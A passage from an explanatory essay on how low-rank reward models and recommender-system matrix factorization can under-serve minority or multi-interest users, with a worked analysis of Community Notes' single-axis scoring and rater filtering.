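r̂_ui = p_uᵀ q_i

Training minimizes the squared error on the observed ratings plus a penalty on large parameter values. The formula matches the low-rank reward model if p_u is the rater weights w_u and q_i is Vᵀe(x,y), the K shared functions' scores for a response.

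Low-rank reward models differ from recommenders in how they get the numbers that represent each item. A recommender scores a fixed catalogue and learns each item's numbers from that item's ratings, whereas a reward model has to score new text, so it computes them from the text's embedding. Its scores therefore can't reflect a quality that the embedding doesn't capture. A recommender can learn such a quality without any description of it, as long as enough people rate the items that have it.

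### Few dimensions, few rankings

A recommender with one dimension (K = 1) can produce only two rankings of its catalogue, one the reverse of the other. With four items, two dimensions allow at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings, and three can allow all 24. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, prove that K dimensions can produce at most n^(2K) complete rankings of n items, whatever the users' weights. This limit rises exponentially with K, but with few dimensions and many items it is a tiny fraction of all possible rankings. For 100 responses and K = 8, the limit is 10³² out of about 10¹⁵⁸ possible rankings.

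10³² is far more than the number of people, so the count alone doesn't prove that anyone is badly served. Which rankings are missing matters more, and here popular items have an advantage. If a user's weights put two popular items above a niche one, any item whose numbers are an average of the two popular items' numbers must also rank above the niche one. Ohsaka and Togashi show that the full set of items that benefit this way is larger, and that it grows as more popular or niche items are added.

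They also trained models of different sizes on films, songs and product reviews. The smallest models recommended the most popular items, and larger ones could cover more of the catalogue. Some pairs of models were almost equally good at finding items users liked, but one recommended a much wider range of items than the other. A developer who chose K by accuracy alone could easily pick the model with the smaller range.

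The difference grew when the models' recommendations determined their later training data. In this simulation, each model was first trained on half of every user's history. It then recommended 50 items per user, added the ones the user had liked to its training data, and repeated the process. On the film data, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than one with 64 in the first round but better later. Most published evaluations cover only the first round. Preference data could have a similar feedback loop, because a language model trained with a reward model often generates the responses that raters compare next.

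### Users with two interests

*The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which the system learned the minority's distinctive taste but ignored everything else those users liked. The simulations had 20,000 users, 500 items and five topics, one of which was unlike the others. The minority, 20% of users, liked that topic and one mainstream topic equally. The system recommended two items to each user.

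| Recommendations to minority users | Trained model | True preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Items from the minority topic | Over 99% | About 45% |
| Pairs that combine two topics | 0% | 30% |

For example, suppose four books have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first and third books always get opposite scores, so at least one of them scores zero or less. Likewise, at least one of the second and fourth scores zero or more. So no user vector can rank both the first and third books above the other two, although each book can rank first on its own.

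A third dimension on which the first and third books both score highly would solve the problem. But in a related simulation with randomly drawn tastes, Guo and colleagues found that using up to 128 dimensions didn't make recommendations more varied, even though prediction error fell. The model had enough capacity, since with 64 dimensions they could usually construct a user vector that ranked a given pair of items at the top, but ordinary training didn't find those vectors.

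This failure occurs because a user with two interests likes an item that matches either one, but a single vector adds the interests together. It is a different problem from a basis or a group that is too small. A fifth of users with a strong preference is easily enough to get a direction under the p·s² rule. The same failure can happen with a linear reward function. A rater might like either a stern answer or a joking one to the question about the father, but dislike a mixture. If the mixture's embedding lies halfway between the other two, its score is the average of theirs, so the model can never rank it last, whatever the value of K.

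Guo and colleagues propose giving each user several vectors and scoring an item by whichever vector rates it highest. They prove that two vectors per user are enough to recommend any two items together, provided each item can rank first on its own. However, their comparison uses the simulated users' true vectors, and learning two vectors from real choices would be harder. With K = 8, two vectors would require 16 weights per rater, but some raters supply only 15 comparisons.

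The simulated users had two interests by design, but the results from real film ratings were similar. Among the 400 most popular films in a MovieLens dataset of about 70,000 users, the trained model recommended only 8.1% of possible pairs to any user, although it could recommend 89% of the films individually. The most similar films appeared together in recommendations almost 100 times as often as the least similar. The users' true preferences are unknown, so it is unclear how many of the missing pairs anybody wanted.

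### When a niche disappears

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) analyses the opposite outcome, in which minority users get only popular items. In its model, the majority and the minority like entirely different items. The system keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings table, those with the largest singular values. If the cut-off falls between the majority's weakest pattern and the minority's strongest, every majority user gets their favourite item and every minority user gets something they don't like.

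Suppose 900 readers rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while 50 readers do the reverse. The singular values are √900 = 30 for the popular book and √50 ≈ 7.1 for the niche one. (Each squared singular value is the number of readers times the squared rating, which is the p·s² rule.) A system that drops singular values below 10 estimates that the 50 readers have zero interest in both books. Under Fedorova and colleagues' tie-breaking rule, it then recommends the popular book to them.

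Other readers can get the niche book recommended to its fans by pretending to like it. If 450 of the 900 rate it 0.9 instead of 0, the second singular value rises to 13.6, so the system keeps both patterns and recommends the right book to all 950 readers. Any number of such readers from 68 to 732 would work. If all 900 did this, however, the second singular value would fall to 5.2, because the two books' ratings would be nearly identical except among the other 50 readers. Fedorova and colleagues prove that coordinated ratings help under certain conditions, but these are stricter than necessary, since they don't cover this example.

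A developer who knew who the 50 readers were could get the same result honestly by giving their ratings slightly more than twice the usual weight in the squared error. Users who have no control over the system can coordinate their ratings instead. In a survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 users of recommendation platforms had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw.

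Scarce data can erase minority preferences from a system's predictions even without a cut-off. Fedorova and colleagues show that if the system has seen none of the minority's positive ratings, the simplest low-rank completion of the table gives every minority item a zero for every user. In a small example, this happens when only 2 of 100 ratings are missing. Other completions may fit the observed ratings equally well, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

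They tested the idea on young-adult books from the website Goodreads, using a fine-tuned language model in place of a low-rank model. The model chose two of four books for each reader, and at least one choice was right for 98.8% of test readers. It did much worse for readers of ten little-known authors. When the other options were by popular authors, the model recommended the little-known author's book in only 47 of the 149 cases in which the reader had shelved it.

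Fedorova and colleagues then altered the training data so that 80% of the readers of popular books also shelved one of the niche books and interacted with one of the authors' earlier books. The model now recommended the niche book in 145 of the 149 cases, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

This doesn't show that the model learned who likes these books, because a model that recommended them to everyone would do just as well on the 149 cases. Overall accuracy wouldn't expose this flaw, since the wrong options were mostly random books and would seldom include one of the ten niche books. A better test would use the niche books as wrong options for readers who don't want them.

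### Who benefits from more dimensions

Sharma and Karypis found that as K increased, predictions improved for users and items with many ratings but got worse for those with few. A developer who raises K to accommodate a rare preference may therefore worsen predictions for everyone who has supplied little data, including those who hold that preference.

Their remedy is to let K depend on the data. One method trains models of several sizes and uses whichever works best for users or items with a similar number of ratings. Another trains a single model but uses only some of its dimensions when either the user or the item has few ratings. A third gives users and items with few ratings more weight in training. Across these methods, error fell by up to 53% for items with few ratings but by at most 8% for users with few ratings. The study also doesn't separate the effect of having few ratings from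 that of having unusual tastes.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes applies matrix factorization to a different purpose. Contributors write notes that add context to posts on X, and others rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core equation for the rating of note n by rater u:

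r_un = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u g_n

- μ is a constant for the whole system.
- h_u is higher for raters who find most notes helpful.
- i_n is the note's general helpfulness after the other terms have accounted for what they can. In the core model, a note needs at least 0.4 to appear.
- f_u and g_n are single numbers for the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match.

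The algorithm uses no viewpoint labels. It finds the axis that best explains disagreement, which *Community Notes by X* describes as running roughly from left to right. Intercepts are penalized more heavily than factors, so fitting uses viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as possible before raising the note intercept i_n.

In the invented example below, μ is 0.2, h_u is zero, and each rater's factor is either −0.8 (left) or 0.8 (right). Nine in ten raters are on the right.

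| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness, i_n | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Viewpoint, g_n | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Predicted rating, left | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Predicted rating, right | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Average over all raters | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Shown publicly | Yes | No |

Note B has the higher average, but its support comes almost entirely from one side. A personalized reward model would use the product f_u g_n to give each rater the note they prefer. Community Notes estimates this product so that it can leave it out of the note's score, then makes one decision for all users.

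The live system also includes a model that, according to X's documentation from March 2025, can delay a note for up to 180 minutes if it predicts the note will lose its helpful status, though matrix factorization still determines the final status. Some topics have separate factorizations, so a rater can have one viewpoint on a war and another on everything else. If a topic's model has too few ratings for a confident result, the system holds the note until it has more. *Community Notes by X* mentions plans for models of separate groups of contributors, and the public code now includes such models. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025) reports that X announced a pilot of another scoring method in November 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from June 2026, still describes a single viewpoint dimension.

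The scoring also removes raters who too rarely agree with its results. It fits the model once, checks how often each rater agreed with the resulting note statuses, and refits the model without those below a minimum, which the public code has set at about two-thirds. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives the remaining raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology.

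### A rater off the main axis

Suppose a rater distrusts notes that rely only on government statements, and rates those notes 0 and all others 1. Half of all notes rely only on such statements, and whether a note does is unrelated to whether it leans left or right or to how helpful other people find it.

The rater is perfectly consistent, but the equation has no term for their concern. Their ratings are unrelated to g_n, so the best f_u is about zero. Their ratings are also unrelated to i_n, so the model's average squared error for them is at least 0.25. Both figures would be the same for someone who tossed a coin for every note. X's delay model treats every rater with a factor between −0.3 and 0.3 as neutral, so it groups this rater with political moderates.

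The filter would probably remove these raters. They agree with a note's final status about half the time, so over 20 notes they have a 6% chance of reaching two-thirds agreement. Separate models for topics wouldn't help much, because notes on any topic can rely on government statements.

A second viewpoint dimension could represent the concern, but it might not give the rater more influence. Suppose 95 raters give a note an average of 0.8, and five who share the concern give it 0. The overall average is 0.76. If the second dimension fully explained the five zeros as a difference in viewpoint, then, ignoring the penalties, the note's general helpfulness would be based on 0.8 instead. The model would represent the five raters correctly, but their objection would no longer lower the note's general helpfulness. In a personalized reward model, by contrast, the extra dimension would change what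 those five people receive.

### How dissenting raters have fared

In September 2022, X began scoring contributors by how well their ratings matched notes' final statuses. Contributors need a high enough score to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the smaller side of the main axis then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and the match in viewpoint between rater and note, f_u g_n, fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters on the smaller side also shifted away from controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

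These findings suggest that dissenters conformed or avoided contested topics, but the evidence is observational. X relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time, and new raters were joining. The model's error on its training ratings also more than doubled. If raters had simply moved towards the consensus, their ratings should have become easier to predict, unless they were bad at guessing what the consensus would be.

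The study covers people who disagree along the main axis. It doesn't measure how raters like the one in the example fare, and no published study seems to.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by the stability of their ratings instead of their agreement with the outcome. Their method fits the equation, measures the variance of each rater's errors, and refits with each rater weighted by one divided by that variance. A committed partisan whose ratings the model predicts to within about 0.2 gets a weight of 1/0.04 = 25, however often they disagree with the outcome. In a test on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by 6%.

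The method protects dissent only where the model can represent it. The rater who distrusts government statements has an error variance of at least 0.25 and so a weight of at most 4, the same as the coin-tosser. The earlier test for patterns in a rater's errors could distinguish these two raters before either loses weight. The method may have mainly improved predictions that were already fairly good and left the large errors in place, which would explain the gap between the two test results, though the gap could have other causes.

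### The case for a single axis

Community Notes has good reasons to keep its model simple. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the system's makers explain that they wanted notes that people who normally disagree would find helpful. The R Street Institute argues that under a majority vote, a large partisan bloc could push its own notes through. One axis is enough to prevent that if most organized disagreement is partisan.

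X's early documentation also gave a statistical reason, which was that more dimensions would risk overfitting the small dataset. X expected to add dimensions as the data grew. The dataset is now much larger, but many contributors still rate few notes, and Sharma and Karypis's results suggest that extra dimensions would worsen predictions for them. Extra dimensions would also give the model more ways to explain away objections, as with the five raters above.

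*Community Notes by X* raises the main argument against a single axis, which is that agreement between left and right is only a proxy for quality. Both sides can share a mistake, and a rater who notices it will look unreliable. X accepts that risk because it has to show everyone the same note. A chatbot can give different people different answers, so a developer of personalized reward models has much less reason to use only one axis.
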